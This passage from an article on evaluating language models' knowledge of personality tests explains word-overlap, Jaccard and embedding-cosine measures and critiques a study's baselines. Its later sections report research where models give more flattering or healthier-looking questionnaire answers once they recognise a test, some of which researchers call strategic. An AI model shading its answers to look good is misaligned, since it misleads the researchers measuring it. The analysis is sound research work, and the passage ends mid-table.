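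Researchers can apply the same idea by asking a model whether it knows each test in a list that mixes real and invented names. Suppose it says yes to 19 of 20 real tests and 12 of 20 invented ones. A "yes" is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a real test as for an invented one (.95 / .60), so it is weak evidence that the model knows any particular test. A "no" isn't conclusive either, since a model may deny or decline to share what it knows, as Claude did when asked to write out the BFI items.

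Asking for a description gives the researcher more to check, but the name of a test can give away much of the answer. Any model could say that the Penn State Worry Questionnaire measures worry. Details that the name doesn't reveal are better evidence, such as that the BFI has 44 items and 16 of them are reverse-scored.

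## How word overlap and semantic similarity are calculated

To judge whether a model had described a test correctly, La Cava and Tagarelli compared its description with an official or expert one, the *reference description*. For each pair, they calculated how many words the texts share and how close they are in meaning. This takes less time than having experts read every description.

The 12 open models in this check date from early 2024 or before and have between 3.8 and 47 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still use the same kinds of calculation.

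### Collecting the descriptions

The researchers asked each model to explain "the main traits" of each of the 16 Myers-Briggs types. They used a similar prompt to ask for the main characteristics and "behavioral examples" of each Big Five factor, so each model had 21 things to describe. They set the temperature to 0.01 to keep random variation small.

The Myers-Briggs reference descriptions came from Myers-Briggs websites. Each has roughly 200 to 300 words under seven headings, including careers, relationships and behaviour under stress. The Big Five descriptions came from a 2008 handbook chapter by John, Naumann and Soto and are much shorter. Each has about 50 to 80 words and contains a few labels, a definition and some examples of behaviour.

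According to the paper, the models' descriptions of the types were based on the seven headings, but the published prompt doesn't include them. A model could answer that prompt well without writing anything about careers or stress.

### Counting shared words

Before counting, La Cava and Tagarelli's program put both texts into lower case and removed punctuation and *stop words*, which are very common words such as "the" and "is". It also reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "friends" became "friend". *Word overlap* is then:

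word overlap = distinct words that both texts contain / distinct words in the text with fewer

One behaviour in the reference description of agreeableness is "Console a friend who is upset". The clean-up reduces this to console, friend and upset. Suppose a model writes "Agreeable people comfort their friends when they are upset", which becomes agreeable, people, comfort, friend and upset. The two sentences share two words and the shorter has three, so the overlap is 2 / 3 = 0.67.

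"Console" and "comfort" count as different words, although they mean nearly the same here. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate generated text, describes this as a general limitation of word-overlap measures, which work less well when an accurate text is worded differently from the reference.

The opposite error can also happen, because word overlap ignores word order. "Prefers ideas to people" and "prefers people to ideas" contain the same three words after the clean-up, so their overlap is 1, the maximum. The clean-up can also remove negations, since many lists of stop words include "not".

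The reference descriptions can lower the score of a correct answer. Two of the three behaviours listed for neuroticism, including "Take it easy and relax", are reversed examples, typical of people low in neuroticism. A correct description of anxious people may not use these words, while a description of calm people probably would.

### The Jaccard index and the effect of length

Another common measure, the *Jaccard index*, has a different denominator:

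Jaccard index = distinct words that both texts contain / distinct words in the two texts combined

Suppose a model's reply has 100 distinct words, the reference description has 30, and they share 7. The word overlap is 7 / 30 = 0.23. The two texts have 100 + 30 - 7 = 123 distinct words between them, so the Jaccard index is 7 / 123 = 0.06. If the reply contained all 30 of the reference's words, the word overlap would be 1, but the Jaccard index would be only 30 / 100 = 0.30.

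A figure for "lexical similarity" therefore means little unless the paper says how it was calculated. How one measure converts to another also depends on the lengths of the texts. A word overlap of 0.26 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.15 if the two texts have the same number of distinct words, but to 0.06 if one has 100 and the other 30.

The Jaccard index works best for texts of similar length, such as questionnaire items. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) used it to check for copying. Lee and Wang gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and asked them to answer another as that person. If the two questionnaires had similar items, a model could do well by repeating the answers it was given. Lee and Wang therefore calculated the highest Jaccard index between any item in one questionnaire and any item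 in the other. Across pairs of questionnaires, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at .70 to .73. These figures changed by no more than .03 when only pairs with low overlap were included, so shared wording explains little of the result.

Word overlap has no penalty for extra length, so a longer reply scores higher by chance. Imagine that a model picks its words at random from 500 that suit the topic, and that the reference contains 30 of them. Each reference word then has a 10% chance of appearing in a reply with 50 distinct words, and a 40% chance of appearing in one with 200:

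| Distinct words in the reply | Shared words expected by chance | Word overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Doubling the length of the reply doubles its expected overlap without reflecting any more knowledge of the test. These numbers are only illustrative, because real writers use some words far more often than others. However, *The illusion of a perfect metric* also lists length bias as a weakness of word-based measures.

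The bias could be large for the Big Five, because the reference descriptions are short. The one for agreeableness has only about 30 distinct words after the clean-up. La Cava and Tagarelli do not report how long the models' replies were, so it is impossible to work out how much of the overlap arose by chance.

### From text to vector

The researchers compared meanings with a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In the design described in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), a language model first computes a list of numbers for each token, based on the token and the words around it. The encoder then averages these lists into one for the whole text.

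Training adjusts the encoder so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. One method compares a starting sentence with two others, one that should be close to it and one that should not. It adjusts the encoder so that the starting sentence's embedding is closer to the first of these than to the second. An encoder can learn this way to give "console" and "comfort" similar embeddings, even though the words share few letters.

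La Cava and Tagarelli used an encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2, which represents each text as 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts, according to *Pretrained Models*, Sentence Transformers' guide to such encoders.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of embedding 1 × length of embedding 2)

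The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here is an example with three numbers instead of 768:

- Reference description: (2, 1, 2)
- Model's description: (1, 2, 2)
- Unrelated text: (2, -2, -1)

Each of these embeddings has a length of 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1. For the reference and the model's description, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. For the reference and the unrelated text, they add up to 4 - 2 - 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. The cosine can range from -1 to 1, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

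Word overlap is calculated from the whole text, but the cosine may leave out the end of a long one. According to Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* page, the encoder is meant for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces. Punctuation marks and fragments of rare words count as word pieces, so a 300-word Myers-Briggs reference description comes close to the limit, and a longer reply from a model could exceed it.

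La Cava and Tagarelli do not mention changing this default. One way around the limit is to embed each sentence separately and take a weighted average of the results. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) does this for texts of several sentences.

### Why cosines from different encoders can't be compared

Two texts with a cosine of 0.7 can be closely related under one encoder and unrelated under another. In one of Sentence Transformers' examples, a question about which planet is known as the Red Planet has a cosine of 0.61 with a sentence about Mars. In another example, which uses a different encoder, a question about where a yam plant stores its food has a cosine of 0.70 with a passage about housing discrimination law.

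This happens because many encoders produce embeddings that all share a large component. In the three-number example, the reference and the unrelated text have a cosine of 0. If the encoder added a fourth number, 10, to both, the products would sum to 100 and each length would be √109, so the cosine would rise to 100 / 109 = 0.92 even though the texts were no more similar than before.

In an extreme case reported by Parupudi (2026) in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, pairs of random sentences encoded with GPT-2, an early language model, had an average cosine of 0.996. The encoder in La Cava and Tagarelli's study does not have this problem. It was one of ten encoders, out of the 19 compared, whose embeddings were well spread out. For those ten, Parupudi found no simple measure that was noticeably better than the cosine.

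Even encoders designed to measure similarity produce scores in different ranges. Tacheny compared six of them with people's ratings of sentence pairs, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that one encoder gave a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76, but for another encoder the average was 0.19. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while all-mpnet-base-v2 gave 17.5% of them a cosine that high and gte-base gave 84.5%. All six encoders still ranked the pairs in a similar order to people, with rank correlations of .81 to .86.

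Researchers can therefore use cosines from a single encoder to rank texts. To compare encoders, they first have to convert the cosines to a common scale. Tacheny did this by fitting a rising curve for each encoder to pairs of texts that people had rated. This cut the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.18 to less than 0.08. On two other sets of rated pairs, the converted scores of different encoders still agreed with one another but matched the human ratings less well.

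The raw cosines of all-mpnet-base-v2 needed little correction to match human ratings on average. Tacheny grouped pairs with similar cosines and found that, in all three sets, a group's average cosine typically differed from its average human rating by only 0.04 to 0.05, although individual pairs could differ by much more. Most of the texts were single sentences, so the result may not apply to personality descriptions of 200 words or more.

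The choice of encoder also matters for texts about personality. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, tested whether scales with similar wording had strongly correlated answers among 502 people who took two personality questionnaires. For the English versions of the items, similarity in wording explained 12% of the variation in these correlations with one encoder, 41% with a second and 49% with a third. La Cava and Tagarelli used only one encoder, and cosines from another might have given a different impression.

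### The results for 12 models

These are each model's averages over the 16 Myers-Briggs types and the five Big Five factors:

| Model | Myers-Briggs word overlap | Myers-Briggs cosine | Big Five word overlap | Big Five cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.229 | 0.691 | 0.306 | 0.732 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.233 | 0.697 | 0.255 | 0.615 |
| SOLAR | 0.222 | 0.684 | 0.298 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.222 | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.652 |
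| Mistral | 0.207 | 0.660 | 0.282 | 0.699 |
| NeuralChat | 0.238 | 0.677 | 0.252 | 0.664 |
| Dolphin | 0.226 | 0.662 | 0.246 | 0.661 |
| Vicuna | 0.191 | 0.676 | 0.238 | 0.698 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.242 | 0.668 | 0.314 | 0.582 |
| Falcon | 0.094 | 0.545 | 0.114 | 0.591 |
| Gemma | 0.220 | 0.732 | 0.241 | 0.661 |
| Phi3 | 0.214 | 0.679 | 0.275 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

For the Myers-Briggs types, on average about a fifth of the distinct words in the shorter text also appeared in the other, compared with about a quarter for the Big Five. The two sets of reference descriptions differ so much in length that the higher Big Five figure doesn't show that the models had learned the Big Five wording better.

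On the Big Five, Llama 2 7B had the highest word overlap of all the models (0.314) but the lowest cosine similarity (0.582). Long replies could produce this combination, because they would contain more of the reference's words by chance, while any material the reference doesn't cover would make their embeddings less similar to the reference's. Falcon was low on both measures. Its word overlap was less than half the average for each test, and its cosine similarities were 0.545 and 0.591.

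Falcon is also the main reason the two measures seem to agree. Across the 12 models, word overlap and cosine similarity correlate at .86 for the Myers-Briggs types and .39 for the Big Five. Without Falcon, the correlations are .08 and -.06. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the two measures rank these models quite differently on how well they described the tests.

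The paper also gives a plus-or-minus figure for every average, and in each of the 24 rows the figure is the same for word overlap and cosine. Two such different measures are unlikely to vary by the same amount every time, so at least one column of these figures is probably a copying error. If the most common figure for the Big Five, ±0.09, is the true standard deviation of the cosines across the five factors, each average has a standard error of 0.04. Most of the differences between models' Big Five cosines would then be too small to rank the models.

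La Cava and Tagarelli conclude from the moderately high cosines that all 12 models know both tests, and from the low word overlap that the models describe them in a different vocabulary from the experts. They did not test what an uninformed description would score. They also found no clear effect of a model's size or architecture. Phi3, the smallest model, had average cosines of 0.679 and 0.717, almost as high as the 0.691 and 0.732 of Mixtral, which is 12 times as large.

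## How to read high semantic similarity with low word overlap

La Cava and Tagarelli read their moderately high cosines and low word overlap as evidence that the models know both tests but describe them in a jargon of their own. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A model's description of a test agrees in meaning with the reference description, because the cosine is fairly high.
2. The two texts differ in wording, because the word overlap is low.
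3. A model that didn't know the test could not have come so close in meaning.
4. A model that was reciting would have used more of the reference's words.
5. So the model knows the test and isn't reciting it.

The measurements at least roughly support the first two statements. The researchers did not test the next two, which are assumptions about what an uninformed model and a reciting model would have written.

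### Why the wording differs

Experts don't seem to describe a test in the same words as each other, so low word overlap is not surprising. Han and colleagues used short definitions of the Big Five traits from a 1999 handbook, whereas La Cava and Tagarelli used a 2008 chapter. Excluding the trait names, the average word overlap between these two expert sources is just under 0.2, compared with the models' average of 0.26.

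For agreeableness, four of the 12 distinct words in the 1999 definition also appear in the 2008 text (trust, altruism, modesty and tender-mindedness), so the overlap is 0.33. For openness, the overlap is 0. The 1999 definition lists words such as "curious" and "artistic", while the 2008 text refers to the breadth and depth of a person's mental life and to watching documentaries. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the 1999 definitions are very short and a long reply picks up more shared words by chance. Still, the models' low overlap can be explained without assuming that they use a special jargon.

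The references also contain details that a good answer would probably leave out. For example, the behaviours listed for agreeableness include lending people things such as milk, and those for conscientiousness include one about dirty dishes.

The Myers-Briggs references go further beyond the question by covering careers, stress and relationships, which the prompt didn't ask about. These subjects take up about 120 of the 276 words in the ENFJ description. An answer that leaves them out can have lower word overlap and cosine similarity, so a low score is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the type.

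Low word overlap shows only that the model wasn't reciting the reference description used in the comparison. Many websites describe the 16 types, and the model could have memorised a different description word for word. To test for this, researchers could compare the model's reply with several published descriptions and look for long runs of identical words, which rarely occur by chance.

### How an uninformed description could score well

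Two texts can get a fairly high cosine just because both are about personality. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) compared the 50 items of a Big Five questionnaire, using an encoder that represents each item as 4,096 numbers. Pairs of items from different traits had a cosine of about 0.57. La Cava and Tagarelli's encoder may give unrelated items lower cosines, but their texts were whole descriptions, which have more in common than two short statements.

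The Myers-Briggs references are especially alike. They all cover the same seven subjects, and for ten of the 16 types, the sentence about extreme stress is almost identical to another type's. ESTPs and ESFPs, for example, both become "withdrawn, distracted and paranoid, with feelings of chronic anxiety". A description of the wrong type could therefore still be quite similar to the reference.

Shared style may add to the similarity. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, warn that embeddings often mix a text's style with its substance. Chatbots and personality websites both tend to use lists of flattering adjectives, which could make their texts more similar regardless of which adjectives they contain.

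A trait's name can also reveal much of its description. From the ordinary meaning of "agreeableness", someone who had never heard of the Big Five could write that agreeable people are kind and easy to get along with. Myers-Briggs codes reveal less, since a model has to know at least what the letters in "ENFJ" stand for. A model that knows this could write a plausible description without having read one.

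The letter J can help tell these apart. In Myers-Briggs, "judging" means preferring to plan and organise, whereas someone who knew only the everyday word would probably write about people who criticise others.

Encoders can give a statement and its opposite a high similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave a higher score, 0.98, despite reversing its meaning.

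*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports high cosines for pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". It illustrates this with MPNet, the model family that includes La Cava and Tagarelli's encoder. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negations with harmless insertions and found that only some encoders distinguished the two.

This weakness matters because personality descriptions are full of opposites. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, items that measure opposite ends of the same trait had a cosine of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for items from different traits. They also cite an example from Hommel and Arslan, in which a widely used encoder gave "I am the life of the party" a higher cosine with "I keep in the background" (0.35) than with "I make friends easily" (0.32).

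A model that confused extraverts with introverts might therefore lose very little similarity. An encoder may tell whole descriptions apart more easily than single items, because descriptions contain more clues, but La Cava and Tagarelli did not check this.

### What a bare 0.67 lacks

To interpret the average Myers-Briggs cosine of 0.67, a reader needs to know what an expert and a writer who knew nothing about the test would each score. Knowing that this encoder's cosines roughly match human similarity ratings on average doesn't help much, because people would probably also rate descriptions of two different personality types as fairly similar.

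Han and colleagues provided a baseline of this kind in another task. They gave 21 models a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asked for the item's exact wording. After removing refusals, they calculated the cosine similarity between each answer and the real item. The average was 0.31, which on its own might suggest some memorization.

But Han and colleagues also compared each real item with a short definition of the trait or value it measures, and found an average cosine of 0.32. The typical model's attempt was therefore no closer to the item than a generic definition. GPT-5 came much closer, with a cosine of 0.56.

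The baseline varies a lot between questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Generic definition | Average of the models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Short Dark Triad | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

GPT-5's score of 0.31 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is no better than the score for a definition would be, but the same score on the Short Dark Triad would be well above the baseline.

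The baseline is useful but imperfect. The Big Five definitions share words with the items, such as "curious", "tense" and "moody", which raises the baseline score above what definitions in different words would give. The task also requires the model to know the item numbers. A model that remembered all 44 items but misnumbered each by one would get every answer wrong, and neighbouring BFI items almost always measure different traits.

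Removing the refusals can also bias the scores, because a model may decline exactly when it hasn't memorized the item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in the study, 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but it declined about 97% of the 96 requests, so that score rests on three replies. GPT-5 declined 69% of the requests for Short Dark Triad items, so its score of 0.70 should also be read with caution.

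The study also shows that a small difference in cosine can hide a large difference in recall. Another language model rated how similar each answer was to the real item, from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). On the BFI, GPT-5's answers had an average rating of 5.74, which indicates nearly perfect recall, and a cosine of 0.67. GPT-5-mini's answers had an average rating of only 3.07, which means slightly dissimilar, but their cosine was 0.58, just 0.09 lower.

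Even nearly perfect answers had an average cosine of only 0.67, so 1 is not always a realistic target. The Myers-Briggs average in La Cava and Tagarelli's study was also 0.67, but the two figures are not comparable because the encoders and the kinds of text were different.

### Comparisons that would give the number a meaning

The easiest control, which requires no new answers from the models, is to compare each of a model's descriptions with the wrong references as well as the right one. With 16 Myers-Briggs types, each model's replies give 16 matched pairs and 16 × 15 = 240 mismatched ones. The Big Five give five matched pairs and 20 mismatched ones. If the matched pairs have clearly higher cosines, the extra similarity can't come from the general subject, the chatbot's style or the layout of the references, because the mismatched pairs share all of those.

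*Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (2025) also groups questionnaire items by similarity and checks whether the groups match the questionnaire's actual scales. The result depends on whether items from the same scale are more similar to each other than to items from other scales, regardless of how high the similarities are overall.

Researchers could also count how many of the 16 descriptions are closer to their own reference than to any other. By chance, one would match on average, and four or more would match only about 2% of the time.

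Each type has four neighbours that differ from it by one letter, and one opposite that differs in all four. If the model's descriptions reflect what the letters mean, and the encoder can detect it, the cosine for mismatched pairs should fall as more letters differ. If the opposite type's reference scores as high as the right one, either the model or the encoder could be the cause. To find out which, a researcher could rewrite a reference so that it describes the opposite type, then measure the cosine between the two versions.

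Some confusions between traits probably come from the encoder. When Yanitski and Westbury grouped their 50 items by meaning alone, two of the five groups mixed most of the extraversion items with five agreeableness items. A model's description of extraversion might therefore be close to the reference for agreeableness even if the model can distinguish the two traits.

Suppose that a model's matched pairs have an average cosine of 0.67. All the figures in this table are invented:

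| Comparison with the reference | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's description, right type | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model's description, wrong types | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Second expert's description, right type | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In case A, a description of the wrong type still gets 0.60, so most of the 0.67 does not depend on the particular type. In case B, the model's descriptions clearly contain something specific to each type. La Cava and Tagarelli's published averages fit either case equally well.

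The second expert's score is needed because a small difference isn't necessarily a poor result. One way to use it is to calculate how far the model gets from the mismatched score towards the expert's:

share of the distance = (right type - wrong types) / (second expert - wrong types)

This gives 0.07 / 0.15 = 47% in case A and 0.37 / 0.45 = 82% in case B. So even in case A the model covers almost half the distance between an irrelevant description and an expert one, but that distance is small because the encoder gives the two similar scores. The percentages are only a rough guide, because equal differences in cosine similarity may not reflect equal differences in meaning. The second expert should also write independently of the first.

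Comparing mismatched pairs doesn't rule out that the writer guessed the description from the name. A description guessed from the word "agreeableness" will also be closer to the agreeableness reference than to the neuroticism one. To control for this, researchers can score texts written from the name alone, preferably by people who have never studied the test, since a model told to ignore what it knows may use it anyway. For the Myers-Briggs types, the writers could get the four words behind the letters. If their texts scored 0.65 in case B, knowledge of the test would account for at most 0.02 of the model's 0.67, even though the model easily beat the mismatched pairs.

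An invented test shows how much similarity a model can achieve by making things up. Researchers would write descriptions of several types for a test that doesn't exist, then ask the model to describe each type from its name. The model can't know the written descriptions, so any similarity must come from the subject, the style and the names. Researchers should also report how often the model replies that it doesn't recognize the test, rather than only averaging the replies that describe the types.

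Any of these results could depend on the encoder, so it makes sense to repeat the comparisons with at least one other encoder. Kainz and colleagues also tested 12 *cross-encoders*, which read two texts together instead of turning each into a separate embedding. For the English versions of their personality items, similarity explained from 1% to 37% of the variation in how strongly people's answers to different scales correlated.

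### Checking for agreement instead of similarity

Even with good controls, a cosine measures how close two texts are, not whether one contradicts the other. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (de Lima Prestes, 2026) compared several automatic measures with human judgement on this point. The study asked five small open models 21 questions about identity, memory, consciousness and similar subjects, repeating each question many times. Ten people then rated how consistently the model had described itself in 80 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair coming from the same model and question.

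These are the rank correlations between each automatic measure and the average human rating:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | .07 |
| Cosine between embeddings | .08 |
| Absence of contradiction | .71 |
| Entailment | .80 |

The last two measures come from a model trained for *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Single raters agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation .56), but the average of all ten had a reliability of .93, so careless rating does not explain the weak results for word overlap and cosine.

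Embeddings can still be useful, since Tacheny found that cosines rank sentence pairs by similarity in much the same order as people do. But de Lima Prestes's raters judged consistency rather than similarity, and both answers in each pair were about the same subject. "I am only a program" and "I am self-aware" are both about what the model is, so an encoder may well place them close together. Descriptions of personality types also share a subject, and whether they agree matters more than whether they are related.

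The result may not fully apply to descriptions of tests. De Lima Prestes deliberately included clearly consistent and clearly inconsistent pairs, which suits a measure of contradiction. The study also used a different encoder from La Cava and Tagarelli's.

To apply the idea to a personality test, researchers could split the model's description into single claims and check each one against the reference. If a model wrote that ENFJs prefer to work alone, the reference would contradict the claim, because it describes ENFJs as sociable. If the model wrote that they remember birthdays, the reference would neither support nor contradict the claim, so it wouldn't count as an error. The researchers could then report the percentages of claims that were supported, contradicted, or neither, instead of one cosine. This would also deal with the sections on careers and stress, since leaving something out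 isn't a contradiction.

### Descriptions of one test, questions from another

Even if the models passed all these checks, La Cava and Tagarelli's conclusion about the Myers-Briggs test would not extend to the questionnaire they gave the models. The reference descriptions came from Myers-Briggs websites, but the 60 questions came from 16Personalities. They didn't use the genuine test because it would have cost about $60 per run, or about $1.2 million for the roughly 20,000 runs they needed.

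16Personalities explains that each system defines the letters in its own way. Two people with the same four letters from different systems may therefore have quite different personalities. The site also measures a fifth trait, self-confidence and sensitivity to stress, which the MBTI doesn't cover. Several of the 60 questions, such as "You rarely feel insecure" and "You often feel overwhelmed", appear to measure this trait.

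A model could have memorized the official ENFJ description without knowing how 16Personalities scores its questions. The researchers could have used the site's own type descriptions as references for a closer match.

The Big Five half of the study has a milder form of the same problem. The references describe the five traits but include nothing specific to the BFI, such as its 44 items or its scoring key. A model could match these descriptions perfectly without having seen the questionnaire, so a high score would show knowledge of Big Five theory rather than of the test.

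### Reading the two scores together

Semantic similarity and word overlap are easiest to interpret when both have a baseline. In this table, "high" means clearly higher than the score for mismatched pairs. La Cava and Tagarelli did not report scores for mismatched pairs.

| Semantic similarity | Word overlap | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model is reciting, or the subject has standard terms that everyone uses | Long runs of words identical to the reference |
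| High | Low | The model knows the content and puts it in other words, recites a different source, or guesses from the name | Texts written from the name alone, and other published descriptions |
| Low | High | The reply contains the right terms among much other material, or is so long that the encoder ignored part of it | Shorter replies, checked claim by claim |
| Low | Low | The model doesn't know the content, refused, or wrote about different aspects of the type | Specific questions with known answers |

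## Whether recognising the test changes the answers

In Han and colleagues' target-score task, most models came close to the scores that the prompt requested. This shows that they can steer their scores, but they won't necessarily do so unasked. *Socially desirable responding* is a tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good, and it matters most when nobody has requested it. On the Big Five, it usually means high scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and a low score for neuroticism.

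To check whether models give more flattering answers when they recognise a test, researchers keep the instructions neutral and vary how easy the test is to recognise. If scores become more flattering as the test becomes easier to recognise, recognition may be the cause, but other things usually change at the same time.

### More items, more flattering scores

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, starting a new conversation for each batch. They also showed models five random items to test whether they could tell where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%.

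As the batches grew, all five of GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The last column shows each change divided by the trait's standard deviation among people. The average change is 1.20 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about the top 12%.

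The other models' answers shifted in the same direction. When prompts contained 10 items instead of 1, the average change ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Salecha and colleagues associate larger changes with better recognition, but this doesn't hold for every pair of models. GPT-3.5 recognised the survey less often than PaLM 2, yet its answers changed more (0.48 against 0.36). The answers of the two versions of Claude 3 changed by 0.29 and 0.62.

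The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The change was about as large with paraphrased items, so it didn't depend on the exact published wording. Three ways of ordering the items gave similar results, as did temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

They also tested whether GPT-4 was merely agreeing with more items, by rewriting the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-scored. On that version, agreeing more would lower the scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The scores still became more flattering, but by 0.37 points instead of about 0.8. With only positively worded items, the change was 0.76 points. A tendency to agree therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain some of it. The reversed items also contained negations, which may have affected the answers in other ways.

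The single-item scores are a questionable baseline. All five are within 0.64 points of the scale's midpoint, and extraversion is exactly 3.00. A model that answered 3 to everything, or picked answers at random, would also score about 3. GPT-4 may therefore have gone from hardly any consistent self-description, rather than an honest one, to a flattering one.

### Anxiety, depression and alcohol

The same comparison with health questionnaires gives a more ambiguous result. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four OpenAI models answer four questionnaires as "a random member of the public". Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times with the items in separate requests and 100 times with all the items together. Higher scores are worse on the first three questionnaires and better on the last:

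| Questionnaire | Models' averages, items separate | Models' averages, items together | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | About 3 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | About 3 |
| AUDIT (alcohol use) | 2.5 to 13.1 | 2.7 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (healthy lifestyle) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the score was significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o's alcohol score barely changed, and GPT-4o mini's average rose from 2.5 to 5.2, which indicates more drinking.

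O'Malley interprets the shift as probable social desirability bias, but seeing the whole questionnaire may instead have helped the models play an ordinary person, who has few symptoms. A model playing a random member of the public should score near the human average. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the score was closer to that average when the items appeared together, though in one case only barely. O'Malley uses the human averages only for orientation, since they come from particular samples, but differences between samples would not easily explain the gap between 3 and 13 on the GAD-7.

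In the therapy study by Khadangi and colleagues, chatbots answered as therapy clients instead of members of the public. These are the GAD-7 scores, out of 21, from the first version of the paper in December 2025:

| Model and mode | Items one at a time | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 |
| Grok, 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
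| Gemini, 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini, 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

In people, a score of 10 counts as moderate anxiety and 15 as severe. Khadangi and colleagues describe the low scores that ChatGPT and Grok gave after identifying a questionnaire as strategic. But ChatGPT's instant mode scored 0 in both conditions, and both Gemini models reported more anxiety when given the whole questionnaire. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because there is only one score for each model in each condition.

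A chatbot's healthy answers may also be literally true. The GAD-7 asks about trouble relaxing and being too restless to sit still, which a program without a body cannot have in the ordinary sense. A score of 0 could therefore come from a model that is giving answers that look healthy, whether or not they fit the role, or from one that has stopped playing a client and is answering as software.

The revised version of July 2026 adds an experiment that weakens the case for recognition as the main cause. The researchers interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini in four styles, with 25 sessions of each, and ended every session with the GAD-7, one item at a time. They then asked whether the model had recognised the test. It named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, yet the scores depended heavily on the interview:

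| Interview style | Average GAD-7 score |
|---|---|
| Warm and supportive therapist | 13.1 |
| Cognitive therapist who asks for more balanced restatements | 14.0 |
| Neutral structured interview | 0.04 |
| Invitation to say if talk of feelings would be misleading | 0.00 |

The last average leaves out one session in which the model declined all seven items. Recognising the GAD-7 doesn't guarantee a low score. In the two therapy styles, the models had already answered, as a client, 13 questions about their fears and failures, and a score of 0 would have contradicted those answers.

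The experiment can't show whether recognition had any effect, because it occurred in every session. The recognition question also came last, when all seven items were in the conversation. A model could have identified the GAD-7 at that point but not when it answered the first item.

### Questionnaire answers and realistic replies

A different approach is to compare a model's questionnaire answers with its responses to text that doesn't look like a test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* did this for eight open models, using 104 real requests for advice or discussion. Each request had five possible replies, and ratings by 681 people linked some of the replies to particular traits or values.

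The researchers did not ask the models to choose a reply. They calculated the log-probability of each model writing each one, and then scored every trait in two steps:

1. For each request, average the log-probabilities of the replies linked to the trait.
2. Average the results over all requests that have such a reply.

This gives an order of traits for each model, which the researchers compared with the order from its questionnaire scores. The average rank correlations were:

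| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
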